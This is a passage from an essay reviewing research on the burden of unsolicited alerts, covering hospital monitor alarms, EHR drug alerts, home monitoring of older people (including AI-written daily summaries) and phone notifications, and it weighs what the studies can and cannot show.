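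Alarms can also affect a nurse's standing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, interviewed 15 nurses in Hangzhou, China, in late 2025. The nurses described constant interruptions, and one said that "your attention gets chopped up". They also felt that the numbers on the monitor exposed them to blame. One nurse watched the screen nonstop for fear that doctors would think the nurse was managing the patient's vital signs badly. Others kept hearing alarms after their shift. A single alarm in front of an impatient doctor may well be worse than a dozen on a quiet night, so the number of alarms may be a poor measure of how intrusive they feel.

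The interviews can't show how common these experiences are. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies, most of them quantitative, and found similar complaints. In one study, 75 percent of nurses said that the frequency and intensity of alarms increased their physical exhaustion. The review included studies regardless of their quality, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than that any particular percentage is accurate.

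Nurses who complain about alarms may still want them. Nakhal, Fawaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 60 nurses at a hospital in Beirut for *Critical care nurses and their clinical reasoning for customizing monitor alarms*. Of these, 72 percent agreed that nuisance alarms disrupt patient care, but 81.7 percent agreed that the alarms on their unit were adequate for alerting staff to changes in a patient's condition.

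Patients hear the alarms too, and usually know much less than staff about what they mean. Drew and colleagues note that the noise interrupts patients' sleep and frightens them and their families. Patients at the researchers' hospital consistently gave it a low score for noise in the satisfaction survey.

### Alerts on a doctor's screen

Electronic health records give doctors a quieter kind of alarm, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccination. Doctors can usually override these alerts, either by dismissing them or by carrying on without following them. A common claim is that they override 49 to 96 percent of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) takes this range from a 2006 review of drug safety alerts by van der Sijs and colleagues.

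Ancker and colleagues analyzed almost 1.6 million alerts that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners received at primary care clinics in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The median clinician accepted 19.4 percent of reminders about recommended care. Clinicians accepted less than 1 percent of drug alerts overall, and the median clinician accepted almost none.

The researchers asked whether clinicians ignored alerts because they had too many to sort through or because they had grown used to them. The results favor the first explanation. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit, and 10 percent less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. If the second effect compounds, a clinician with 20 points more repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders.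 However, these are differences between clinicians and do not prove that removing reminders would raise acceptance by the same amount.

A study by Ancker and colleagues gives little support to the idea that clinicians accept an alert less often simply because they get used to it. The study could follow only six new reminders for long enough to check, and acceptance started high and then fell for just one of them. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season.

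Repeating an alert to a clinician who has already rejected it looks especially futile. Once a clinician had overridden a drug alert for a patient, the chance that they would override the next instance was 99.9 percent. A repeat could still be useful if the patient's condition has changed, but most repeats seem to have taken a moment of the clinician's attention for no benefit.

Override rates are a poor measure of how burdensome alerts are, because a doctor may have good reason to override an alert that took half a second to read and caused no annoyance. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a measure of alert fatigue. Only one review used such a measure, which was a count of alerts. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes. This would be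 an improvement because it would separate sensible overrides from dangerous ones. But a doctor who kept responding correctly while growing more exasperated would show no alert fatigue by this measure.

Software that predicts illness can create the same problem. Epic, a major American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 percent of stays. Only about 12 percent of those involved sepsis, and the model missed two thirds of all sepsis cases. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, so the 2021 figures do not describe the current version. But they show that a system can give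 many needless alerts and still be poor at catching emergencies.

### Turning alarms off

Hospitals can reduce the burden by removing alarms that rarely matter, but they do not always agree on which ones. At a San Francisco hospital, monitors sounded 4,361 alarms in a month for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a heart rhythm that, according to guidelines, needs no treatment in hospital. About 95 percent of these alarms were false, and none was associated with an emergency resuscitation call, so the hospital turned them into silent messages. Drew and colleagues expected this change to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, but they published too early to report how patients fared afterward.

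In a project at Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues instead raised the same alarm to the highest level of urgency so that nurses would be sure to look at it. They still reduced audible alarms by 89 percent overall, mainly by changing limits and silencing lower-level alarms, and reported no harm to patients from missed events.

That is encouraging, but harm from a missed alarm is rare enough that a small project could easily fail to detect it. Suppose that silencing an alarm caused one extra death per 1,000 patients, which would be terrible. Among 461 patients, the number in the San Francisco study, there would still be a 63 percent chance of no extra deaths.

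Removing alarms may also help nurses less than one would expect from the numbers. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* describes a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that switched off ten kinds of alarm or tone, lowered the volume of others and added a ten-second delay to an oxygen alarm. The unit also tightened a few alarm limits. The paper compares nurses' attitudes before and after, and concludes that these changes and standard staff training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Gains with on-screen alerts have also been modest. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 percent of drug interaction alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones, and 86 percent afterward.

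Another option is to let nurses adjust the limits for each patient. This would have helped with the San Francisco patient whose heart rate stayed just above 130. But a nurse with several urgent tasks may not get around to it, and in some hospitals nurses can't change the settings on their own. At the children's hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in 2012 and 2013, changing them required a physician's order. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should detect when an alarm keeps repeating and prompt the nurse to decide whether to change the limit. A single prompt would be less intrusive than hundreds of beeps.

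### Did anyone misjudge the burden?

The evidence so far shows that alarms are frequent and mostly non-actionable, and that many nurses find them burdensome. It does not show that designers expected otherwise. Manufacturers may know that their alarms are a nuisance but worry more about being held responsible for a missed emergency. A family may sue if a monitor fails to detect that a patient's heart has stopped, but is unlikely to sue over an unnecessary alarm.

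If this explanation is right, the fault lies in how manufacturers weigh the burden, not in how they estimate it. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* offers some indirect support, stating that manufacturers "purposely" give alarms a low specificity, which means accepting a high rate of false alarms. Manufacturers who do this presumably know that there will be a lot of noise, but this does not show that they know how bad the noise is for nurses, or that lawsuits are the reason.

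Fear of liability also does not explain everything. It gives manufacturers no clear reason to ignore leads that show a normal heartbeat, since using them should reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies, though manufacturers might still fear blame if a new method failed or think the improvement not worth the expense. Manufacturers also did not choose all the noisy settings. The factory setting for accelerated ventricular rhythm was a silent message, but the San Francisco hospital had made it and several other alarms audible before reversing its decision.

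Some alarms persist because monitors haven't been updated to reflect changes in medicine. In the late 1960s, doctors believed that certain extra heartbeats led to dangerous rhythms, so monitors alerted staff to the extra beats. In 1989, a large trial found that patients given drugs to suppress abnormal rhythms died more often than those given a placebo. The extra beats have generally required no action since then, yet the San Francisco monitors still produced 854,901 alarms for them in a month, mostly as silent messages. The original designers may have judged the burden of these alarms correctly, but the alarms are now less beneficial.

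Researchers in these studies did not ask the engineers who chose the factory settings, or the hospital staff who changed them, how burdensome they expected the alarms to be. They measured only the recipients' side, so we can't tell whether the engineers and staff overestimated or underestimated the burden, or by how much. Underestimation, legal caution and neglect all seem plausible explanations, but the existing data can't separate them.

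### When a high false-alarm rate is right

A hospital could also estimate the burden correctly, give it full weight and still accept many false alarms, because a missed alarm can kill. According to Zhu and colleagues, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. The true number may be several times higher.

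In the 2017 video study, there were about 234 non-actionable alarms for every actionable one. Under Horvitz's rule, an alarm with those odds is worth sounding if the benefit of an actionable alarm is more than 234 times the burden of a non-actionable one. Almost anyone would accept those odds if each actionable alarm saved a life, but many do far less. In the 2015 study, an alarm could count as actionable because it led a nurse to consult a colleague at the bedside.

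The average is also the wrong number for deciding where to set a limit, because that decision depends on the value of the alarms that a slightly looser limit would remove. Those alarms are probably less important than the rest. An alarm system can be well worth having overall even if thousands of its alarms are not worth sounding.

The San Francisco data on ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, include 168 true alarms, leaving aside one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds or longer, and all 12 were life-threatening, so waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm would have been reckless. Waiting 10 seconds would have removed 85 percent of the true alarms and kept all 12 of the dangerous ones. A clinical trial would have to test whether that delay would itself harm anyone.

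Needless alarms can also endanger patients. In an interview, one nurse told Zhu and colleagues about a coworker who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly fell. Somebody had silenced the blood pressure alarm. The staff resuscitated the patient, who did not recover as well as they had hoped.

Because of this, the most sensitive monitor is not always the safest. Suppose one monitor detects 95 percent of emergencies but sounds so often that staff respond in time to only 90 percent of its true alarms. Patients then get timely help in 85.5 percent of emergencies. If a less sensitive monitor detects 90 percent of emergencies and staff respond in time to 98 percent of its true alarms, patients get timely help in 88.2 percent. These numbers are invented, and no study discussed here measured both the detection rate and the timely response rate in the same hospital. A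 hospital would need to know both rates even if it cared only about its patients and not about how its nurses felt.

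## Monitoring older people at home

Monitoring at home can feel intrusive even when it is silent, whereas a hospital monitor intrudes mainly by making noise. Researchers have mostly studied three kinds of home monitoring. Location tracking shows a relative where an older person goes outside the home, usually through a phone or a wearable device. Activity sensors detect movement in a room or the opening of a door, and software uses these signals to infer whether the person is up and about. Web cameras let a relative look into the room at any time.

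Someone other than the person being watched often chooses the device. One man interviewed for *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* had put a camera in his mother's room and felt uncomfortable when he saw her changing clothes. Another participant's community had installed a camera to stop the participant's father from getting lost, and it also recorded everyone else in the living room. *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place* (Berridge, 2024) lists ways families get devices into use, including persuasion, pressure, ultimatums and hiding the device.

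Berridge, a social work researcher at the University of Washington, also describes an informal survey of 42 officials who investigate the abuse and neglect of vulnerable adults. Forty had seen web cameras in homes or care facilities, or believed they were in use there. Of the 41 who answered a question about their concerns, 25 had been unsure whether the person being monitored had agreed to the device or had any say in it. Only one official had met someone who objected to a device already in place. This may be because few people minded, or because few knew about the device or felt able to complain.

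### Ten mothers and their children

Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 women, aged 77 on average, and 10 of their adult children, aged 50 on average. The women had several chronic conditions, lived alone in or near a mid-sized American city, and received home-delivered meals from Meals on Wheels. Two thirds were on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, which already paid for in-home surveillance devices in some states.

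Berridge interviewed each person alone, at home, for 45 to 90 minutes. She introduced each device with a story about a fictional woman called Theresa, then asked the mothers what they thought of it for themselves and the children what they thought of it for their mothers. She also showed them seven cards and asked how the device would affect the value printed on each: safety, independence, privacy, freedom, the relationship with the family member, social life and self-esteem (which the paper's abstract calls identity).

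All the women could explain in their own words what each device recorded, who would see the information and how. All ten children had expected their mothers not to understand even the devices' basic function. Seven didn't think it was important for their mothers to understand fully. One daughter preferred to leave out the details of a camera because they would make it "seem too imposing".

Meals on Wheels had passed the invitation only to women it thought could cope with an interview about new technology, so the result doesn't show that older women in general would understand these devices. But the children were judging these particular mothers and were wrong about all of them.

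The children were also more willing to use every device:

| Device | Mothers open to using it | Children open to using it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No mother favored a device that her child opposed. If being open to a device counts as favoring it, one pair disagreed about location tracking, three about sensors and six about cameras. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, all six disagreements about cameras would go the same way only about one time in 32. For sensors, the chance is one in four, so the evidence is much weaker.

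Privacy was the most common objection in both groups. Mothers and children defined it in much the same way, as not being watched and being free to do as they pleased. Most of the mothers worried that monitoring could expose a romantic relationship. One, who opposed the sensors, told Berridge at the end of the interview that she was in love. Another mother said a camera would make her afraid to go to the refrigerator for food she wasn't supposed to eat.

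### Misjudging a parent or overruling her

This evidence is unusually direct because both members of a pair answered questions about the same device. However, the table compares what mothers and children wanted, so it does not directly show how closely children's estimates of the burden matched their mothers' reports. A daughter may want a camera because she thinks her mother won't mind it, or she may want it despite knowing that her mother will.

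In the interviews, four adult children underestimated how intrusive their mothers would find monitoring. Three were already considering a camera and said it would not affect their mothers' privacy, but all three mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy. Another daughter expected her mother to accept any of the devices if they put the family at ease, but the mother compared sensors to being checked on by the Gestapo.

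Others correctly predicted how their mothers would feel. One said, "My mother would hate that, and I would love it." Nine of the ten were confident that they could talk their mothers into accepting monitoring, though some of them expected resistance first. A more accurate estimate would not have changed these children's minds, because they already knew how their mothers felt. Some relatives hold back because they expect a parent to object. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of only children whose parents live far away, one participant imagined a parent refusing to share heart-rate data by saying, "You are my child, not my doctor."

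Ten pairs are too few to show how common each kind of case is. All the parents were women, 25 of the 28 participants were white, and none of the mothers was using the devices. The study also didn't test whether the mothers would come around, as their children were confident they would. Reamy and colleagues (2011) found something somewhat similar in a larger study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their caregivers. As Berridge and Wetle summarize it, caregivers consistently underestimated how important five values were to the person they cared for. One of the five was safety, so the caregivers were not simply putting safety ahead of everything else.

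Talking seems to help care partners learn what the person prefers, as it helped the married couples predict each other's attitudes. Berridge reports on 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease who worked through a web-based guide to monitoring technology with their care partners and recorded their preferences. The partners' knowledge of those preferences became 30.5 percent more accurate. Some of that gain may come from remembering a recent conversation, but a partner who remembers it when choosing a device is still better informed.

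### A burden without a moment

A designer can make an alert less intrusive by waiting until the recipient is free. Waiting doesn't help with a camera that is always on, because its burden doesn't come from an event that the person can dismiss. Researchers also have no event to count, and the burden may be greatest on a day when nothing happens.

Horvitz's rule for acting unasked therefore needs a different form. Suppose that monitoring has a burden of c for each day it is in place. Let r be the chance of an emergency on any given day, d the share of emergencies in which monitoring brings help sooner, and V the benefit of that help. Monitoring is worthwhile for the person if

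r × d × V > c.

If someone has a serious fall once every two years and monitoring brings faster help in 80 percent of cases, one faster rescue must outweigh about 913 days of being monitored for monitoring to be worthwhile. For someone just out of hospital who would fall once every 60 days, it only has to outweigh 75 days. Most people would accept either amount of monitoring to save their life, but perhaps not to get help with a bruised knee ten minutes earlier.

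The formula leaves out reassurance, which also builds up daily. If the older person feels safer, c falls and may even become negative, but c doesn't change if only the daughter feels better.

The daily burden may also change over time as people get used to a sensor or learn what it reveals. Berridge and Wetle cite a study by Boise and colleagues (2013) in which most people accepted home monitoring, but 60 percent of users had concerns about privacy or information security. These concerns increased after a year.

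Part of the burden is that people stop doing things. The mother who was afraid to go to the refrigerator might go without the snack, and the camera would record an uneventful afternoon. A relative could easily conclude that the monitoring bothered no one.

Monitoring can also change how a family behaves. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Porwal and colleagues, 2022) cites an ethnographic study of people with dementia and their caregivers. Some caregivers who used sensors and fall detectors restricted the person's movements, took away privileges and visited less often. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues, 2025), older people feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk" about moving out. For people with that fear, losing their home may be the worst consequence of a sensor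 meant to help them stay there.

### Older adults and caregivers in 2026

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, commissioned two much larger surveys in March 2026. *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026) reports answers from 1,000 American adults aged 55 and over and 1,005 people who cared for an older adult. Each respondent read about two of four imaginary products.

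Caregivers were more comfortable than older adults with all four technologies. The gap was widest for an AI companion that let caregivers look in through a camera on the television. Among caregivers, 43.9 percent said they would be comfortable using it, compared with 28.5 percent of older adults. The gaps were 13.8 percentage points for an app that saved money on groceries and prescriptions, 8.6 for a pill dispenser that alerted caregivers to missed doses, and 6.9 for an AI financial manager.

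Wrigley concludes that the gap is widest for products with monitoring features. The camera result fits this, but the savings app had a larger gap than the pill dispenser, even though the dispenser monitors people by telling caregivers about missed doses. The savings app collected location and health data, so older adults may have been reacting as much to what the company would learn as to what their family would.

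The surveys don't show that caregivers misjudge older people's feelings. The caregivers were not paired with the older adults, many of whom may not have needed care, as their average age was 68. Older adults also rated their comfort with using the product, while caregivers rated theirs with using it "as a caregiver". A caregiver can be comfortable looking through a camera without expecting the older person to be comfortable in front of it.

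Another pair of questions came closer to measuring misjudgment. Older adults said whether they would trust their caregiver to use the caregiver features in a way they were comfortable with, and caregivers said whether the people they cared for would trust them to use those features in their best interests. Comparing the answers would have roughly shown whether caregivers overestimated how much they were trusted, but Wrigley's analysis does not include that comparison.

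Waldo, Wrigley and Montezemolo (2026), in *AgeTech*, state that older adults "experience" the look-in camera as highly invasive, but nobody had experienced it because the product did not exist. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Survey* (2026), 50.9 percent of older adults were unsure whether the products respected privacy.

*A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace, 2026) describes a planned study of real pairs of older adults and their adult children in daily life. For ten days, each person would look at AI-generated sketches of their own activities and say whether they would share them with the other and want to receive similar ones. This would measure how much the information one person wants to see differs from what the other wants to share. To measure misjudgment, the researchers would also have to ask the children to predict their parents' answers.

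### A morning summary written by AI

*An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) followed one mother and son who used a monitoring system for three months. The mother was 81, healthy and independent. Her son lived 20 minutes away and usually called on Sundays. She wore a smartwatch, and the researchers put 33 sensors in her apartment, including on doors, drawers and the refrigerator. Each morning a language model turned the data into a short account of her day and night. She had about an hour to delete sentences before the system sent it to her son.

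Beforehand, neither of them expected much trouble. The mother looked at a week of sample summaries and was comfortable sharing everything. Two other older women the researchers interviewed also had no objections, and one called herself "an open book". Most of the 12 relatives interviewed predicted that the older people in their own families wouldn't object either.

Once the summaries to her son started, the mother complained that they made it look as if she did nothing. In one, the model wrote that she had "remained mostly sedentary" and done some light activity around the home. When she went through the summaries with the researchers, she found few factual errors, but the overall impression was wrong. Most of the sensors were indoors, so the summaries covered the kitchen at length and her three daily walks with the dog only briefly.

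The researchers told the model to mention when the woman left the apartment and later gave it her usual routine. It then reported a nap on an afternoon when she had been at the doctor's. She sent her son a correction and suggested that the summary could just say his mother had woken up alive. She told the researchers that the errors annoyed her but weren't a big deal. In this case the researchers also had her son's account. He thought the message was a joke and seems to have slightly underestimated her annoyance.

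She misjudged him as well. After he asked for more detail, the summaries began to include changes in her heart rate, and she worried that these would alarm him. They didn't; when one summary showed a low reading at four in the morning, he assumed she had been asleep. He could have relieved this part of her burden by telling her he wasn't alarmed, but they rarely discussed such things, and at one point they had not spoken by phone for about two weeks.

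The burden seems to have been limited. She deleted only ten sentences, on three of the 90 days with a summary, and both of them asked to keep the system at the end. The system also didn't replace their calls and emails. Li and colleagues chose a family with little at stake, and one pair can't show what happens in most families. But the case is a reason to be careful with surveys about imaginary devices, since even the person being monitored didn't foresee what would bother her.

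### When people welcome it

Some of the older mothers who spoke to Berridge and Wetle thought location tracking would give them more freedom, because they could go out knowing somebody would find them if they fell. A few of these women were also uneasy about their children always knowing where they were.

Acceptance also depends on need. Schoenfeld and colleagues surveyed 112 adults aged 50 and over, mostly college graduates, in the New York area between 2018 and 2022. The odds that they would accept as many sensors as necessary were 2.21 times as high when they imagined being sick as they were in general. For example, if 40 percent would accept the sensors in general, about 60 percent would accept them when sick. The odds of accepting several sensors in the bedroom were 3.66 times as high when sick as when healthy.

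This could mean that sick people mind being monitored less, or that they mind just as much but have more to gain. People were asked how "comfortable" they would be, which combines how much they mind monitoring with how much they expect to gain from it. The difference matters after recovery, when the benefit falls but the sensors may stay in place.

Many of Schoenfeld's participants looked after a spouse or another relative. As caregivers, they too wanted monitoring, for the peace of mind of knowing that everything was all right at home while they ran errands. The disagreement between mothers and children may therefore have less to do with age than with whether a person expects to monitor or be monitored.

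How intrusive monitoring feels also depends on the type of device. Participants reacted badly to any sensor that could produce an image of the body, even from heat or radio waves, so the engineers switched to a radio-based system that produces no images. The engineers may have underestimated how intrusive such images would feel, but nobody recorded what they had expected. The older people living alone cited in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* had no concerns about intrusiveness as long as there were no video cameras.

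Monitoring can also replace more intrusive checks by staff. A care home resident quoted in *Sleep in Residential Aged Care* could not get back to sleep after staff looked in at 11 p.m. In *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?*, staff reported that residents slept better when sensors reduced the need for night rounds, but also complained of late and false alarms. *Sustainable Innovation In UK Care Homes* (Nguyen, Wark and colleagues, 2025) mentions a pilot study in which listening devices were associated with fewer falls at night and better well-being during the day.

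The Finnish evidence comes from staff, who also benefit because monitoring spares them the rounds. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* cites a survey in which hospital patients and families found video monitoring less intrusive than having an observer in the room. The survey's sample size was not reported, and a hospital patient has less privacy to lose than somebody at home. Still, a person who would otherwise have a stranger by the bed may reasonably prefer the camera.

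### The pause button

Berridge and colleagues asked 825 American adults, 496 of them over 64, how they would feel about monitoring by the relative or friend most likely to care for them. About 71 percent of the drivers would be at least somewhat comfortable with that person tracking their location while they drove. The figure was 58 percent for audio recording at home to detect early signs of dementia, and 62 percent for a video-chat robot that the other person could steer around the house. In a pandemic, 73 percent would be comfortable with the robot.

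The respondents also wanted forms of control that were not standard. Ninety-four percent said it was very or extremely important to be able to pause a device when they wanted privacy, 84 percent wanted to try a device before deciding to keep it, and 67 percent wanted their helper to ask now and then whether they had changed their mind.

Berridge and colleagues conclude that people's comfort depends on having these options. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it, because nobody rated the same device with and without a pause button. The sample was also 96 percent white, and 74 percent had a college degree. The review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) offers some support from other studies, in which older adults were more comfortable with devices with visible signals, such as a light that comes on when a microphone is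 live.

Switching the sensors off for two hours a day could remove much of the burden of monitoring if the person spent those hours bathing or with a guest. The sensors would still cover 92 percent of emergencies if these were equally likely at every hour, but a wet bathroom is a likely place to fall, so pausing during baths could miss more of them.

Pausing the sensors can also reveal something, since a daughter who sees them switched off every Saturday evening may guess why. The system that Li and colleagues tested avoided this problem by not telling the son when his mother deleted a sentence from a summary. During an interview, he realized that deletions might explain why the summaries contained so little and said he would be fine with that, although his mother had not yet deleted anything.

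## Phone notifications and health prompts

Designers can try to choose a better moment to send a phone notification, which they can't do with an always-on camera. In the early 2000s, researchers began using pop-up windows on desktop computers to measure how much the timing of an interruption matters to people.

### Interruptions in the laboratory

Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001), in *The Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance, Annoyance, and Anxiety*, believed they were the first to measure how annoying people found interruptions from software. Their 50 participants did short tasks on a computer, such as adding four-digit numbers or answering questions about a passage. Now and then a window appeared with a news summary that needed a headline or a stock market scenario that needed a decision. Half the participants got these windows about halfway through a task, and the other half just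 after finishing one. Both groups had the same tasks and number of windows, so only the timing differed.

Five years later, *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) gave a fuller analysis of the same experiment. Participants rated their annoyance from 1 (not annoying) to 25 (intolerable). The average rating was 11.4 among people interrupted in the middle of tasks and 7.3 among people interrupted between tasks. Anxiety rose during the session in both groups, but nearly twice as much among those interrupted in the middle of tasks.

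The group interrupted mid-task also made about twice as many errors. They made errors just as often on uninterrupted tasks, perhaps because they were keeping some attention free for the next interruption. A designer who looked only at what happened right after each interruption would miss the errors on uninterrupted tasks.

The time people lost was only a rough guide to how annoyed they were. Excluding time spent on the window itself, an interruption added about 3.6 seconds to a task that involved reading a tournament chart and 3.4 seconds to one that involved reading a passage. Yet people rated interruptions 8.7 for annoyance during the chart task and 13.4 during the passage task.

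Bailey and colleagues wrote down some predictions beforehand, so this is one of the few cases where we can compare what researchers expected with what recipients reported. They predicted that a window appearing just after a task would be equally annoying whatever the task had been. But people rated the annoyance of such windows at 10.3 after adding numbers and 4.8 after filling in a form. One participant explained that the harder the task was, the more they wanted a break before dealing with a window. The researchers had overlooked that people may want the gap between two tasks for themselves. Their prediction compared tasks without giving a level of annoyance, so we can't say whether they overestimated or underestimated how annoying the windows would be.

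Participants had to deal with each window immediately and had no personal use for the news or stock prices. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore notifications and are glad to get some of them.

### Finding the breaks in a task

In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tried to predict good and bad moments to interrupt someone from the structure of the task. They showed 25 people screen recordings of three tasks and asked them to list the large steps and then the small ones. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps that most viewers had identified, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that few viewers agreed on. For someone editing a document, a good moment was just after correcting a spelling mistake, and a bad one was while typing the correction.

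Sixteen other people then did the tasks, and a full-screen news item interrupted them at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all. Annoyance was 56 percent higher and frustration 49 percent higher at the worst moments than at the best. Random moments were 43 percent more annoying than the best ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. Adamczyk and Bailey found no difference in how long people took to get back to work, although their software recorded times only to the second.

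In one of the three tasks, people watched a short video and summarized it. The worst time to interrupt them was during the video, when the news item covered the picture while the narration continued. Many people turned the sound down until they had dealt with the news item. Some of the annoyance in that task probably came from missing part of the video and had little to do with the mental steps involved.

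Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, looked for a more objective way to choose between breaks in a task. In earlier experiments, they had measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, to find the breaks at which workload was lowest and highest. The 12 people they then interrupted took 2.1 seconds to resume the task after interruptions at the low-workload breaks and 6.7 seconds after interruptions at the high-workload breaks.

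The annoyance ratings were less clear, averaging 1.69 at the supposedly best moments and 2.07 at the supposedly worst, a difference that was not significant at the 5 percent level. Random moments averaged 2.35, higher than the supposedly worst ones. So this method predicted delay better than annoyance, while the earlier experiment had found a clear difference in annoyance and none in delay. With samples this small, either result could be due to chance. But software that picks moments to minimize delay may not pick the ones that people mind least.

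The good and bad moments were often only seconds apart, so an app that could tell them apart would often need to wait only briefly. But in both experiments a researcher watched the participant's screen and triggered the interruption by hand. An app on a phone lying face down on a desk has far less information about what the user is doing.

### A day without notifications

*Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2016) cites a log study in which people received about 63.5 phone notifications a day, or about one every 15 minutes over 16 waking hours. To find out how notifications affect people, Pielot and Rello asked 30 volunteers to turn off all alerts on all their devices for 24 hours and compared that day with a normal one.

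On a five-point scale, agreement with "I felt distracted" fell from 2.6 on the normal day to 1.9 without alerts, and agreement with "I felt productive" rose from 3.4 to 3.9. But worry about missing notifications rose from 1.8 to 2.9, and people felt less connected with their social group. Stress did not change significantly, possibly because worry offset the benefit of fewer distractions. One participant's friend got angry at not receiving a reply, and the participant then spent the whole afternoon with phone in hand.

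The experiment was short because the researchers couldn't find enough people willing to do it for a week. Some of the worry might fade over a longer period as friends and colleagues learned to expect slower replies.

Some people also misjudged how the day would feel. One participant almost declined to take part because she "thought it would be horrible". Afterward she said she had felt less stressed than usual and now realized how much her WhatsApp groups stressed her. People may underrate the burden of notifications until they spend a day without them, much as nurses grow numb to alarms.

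People who planned to turn off some notifications mostly wanted to keep messages from other people and silence the rest, though a few specifically wanted to silence group chats. Earlier research summarized by Pielot and Rello found that people who got more email notifications were more stressed, but found no such link for other notifications. Email alerts may not have caused the stress, since a bad day at work can bring both more email and more stress.

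Thirteen of the 30 said they would use Do Not Disturb or a similar mode in future. Two years later, 60 percent of those who had planned to use such settings more were still doing so, according to *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Blogthinkbig's summary of the research. By contrast, in a 2010 study by Iqbal and Horvitz, 20 office workers turned off email alerts for a week, and all of them turned the alerts back on. They knew the alerts disrupted their work but valued knowing what had come in. People who leave notifications on may therefore still find them burdensome.

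Pielot and Rello cite a finding that only about 10 percent of people change the notification settings for individual apps.

### What clicks and visits leave out

Companies rarely ask people how a notification felt. They mostly count how often people open notifications and visit the app. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, last updated in March 2025, lists the predictions Facebook's software makes before sending a notification. One is how likely the person is to "want to receive this notification". The listed inputs are the person's past clicks on that type of notification, their device, and the time since they last used Facebook or looked at their notifications.

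People may click a notification because it is useful, because they are bored, or because the wording made them anxious. They may also welcome one they never click, such as a reminder of a friend's birthday that they can read on the lock screen.

Facebook also predicts whether a notification will lead the person to turn notifications off. That comes closer to measuring burden, but it misses people who find notifications annoying and leave them on.

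Click counts can also mislead a company about whether its notifications are well timed. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) describes a week-long test of software that chose when to deliver notifications. The click rate rose by 2.5 percent, which the paper presents as a sign of better timing. It may well be, but Iqbal and Bailey's results are a reason to ask recipients about the timing too.

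*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter researchers, explains why a system that maximizes immediate opens sends too many notifications. Sending one with a 1 percent chance of being opened always scores higher than sending nothing, because an unsent notification can't be opened. The harm comes later, when people start ignoring notifications or turn them off. The researchers therefore built a model that also counted future opens, giving less weight to those further off.

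The model used each person's current streak of opened or ignored notifications. In Twitter's data, people were more likely to open a notification if they had opened the last few, and less likely if they had ignored them. Some of this pattern has nothing to do with the notifications, since a person might ignore everything on weekdays. The researchers tried several assumptions about how much of the pattern was causal. For each one, they calculated the minimum probability of a person opening a notification that would make it worth sending.

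They tested the results on Twitter users for 33 days. These are some of the changes compared with Twitter's existing system, which already held back notifications that people were unlikely to open:

| Policy | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, up to a daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Best version of the model | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
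| More cautious version, with a lower daily limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

O'Brien and colleagues prefer the second policy because it improved all of these measures. But a company that cared only about daily users would choose the first, and one that cared only about the share of notifications opened would choose the third. By these figures, people opened the extra notifications under the first policy only about a sixth as often as the usual ones. Daily users still increased, partly because anyone who opens a notification counts as a user that day.

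The share of people who kept notifications turned on did not change significantly under any policy. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to how rarely people change that setting. They acknowledge that opening a notification doesn't guarantee that the person found it useful.

### Sending fewer notifications

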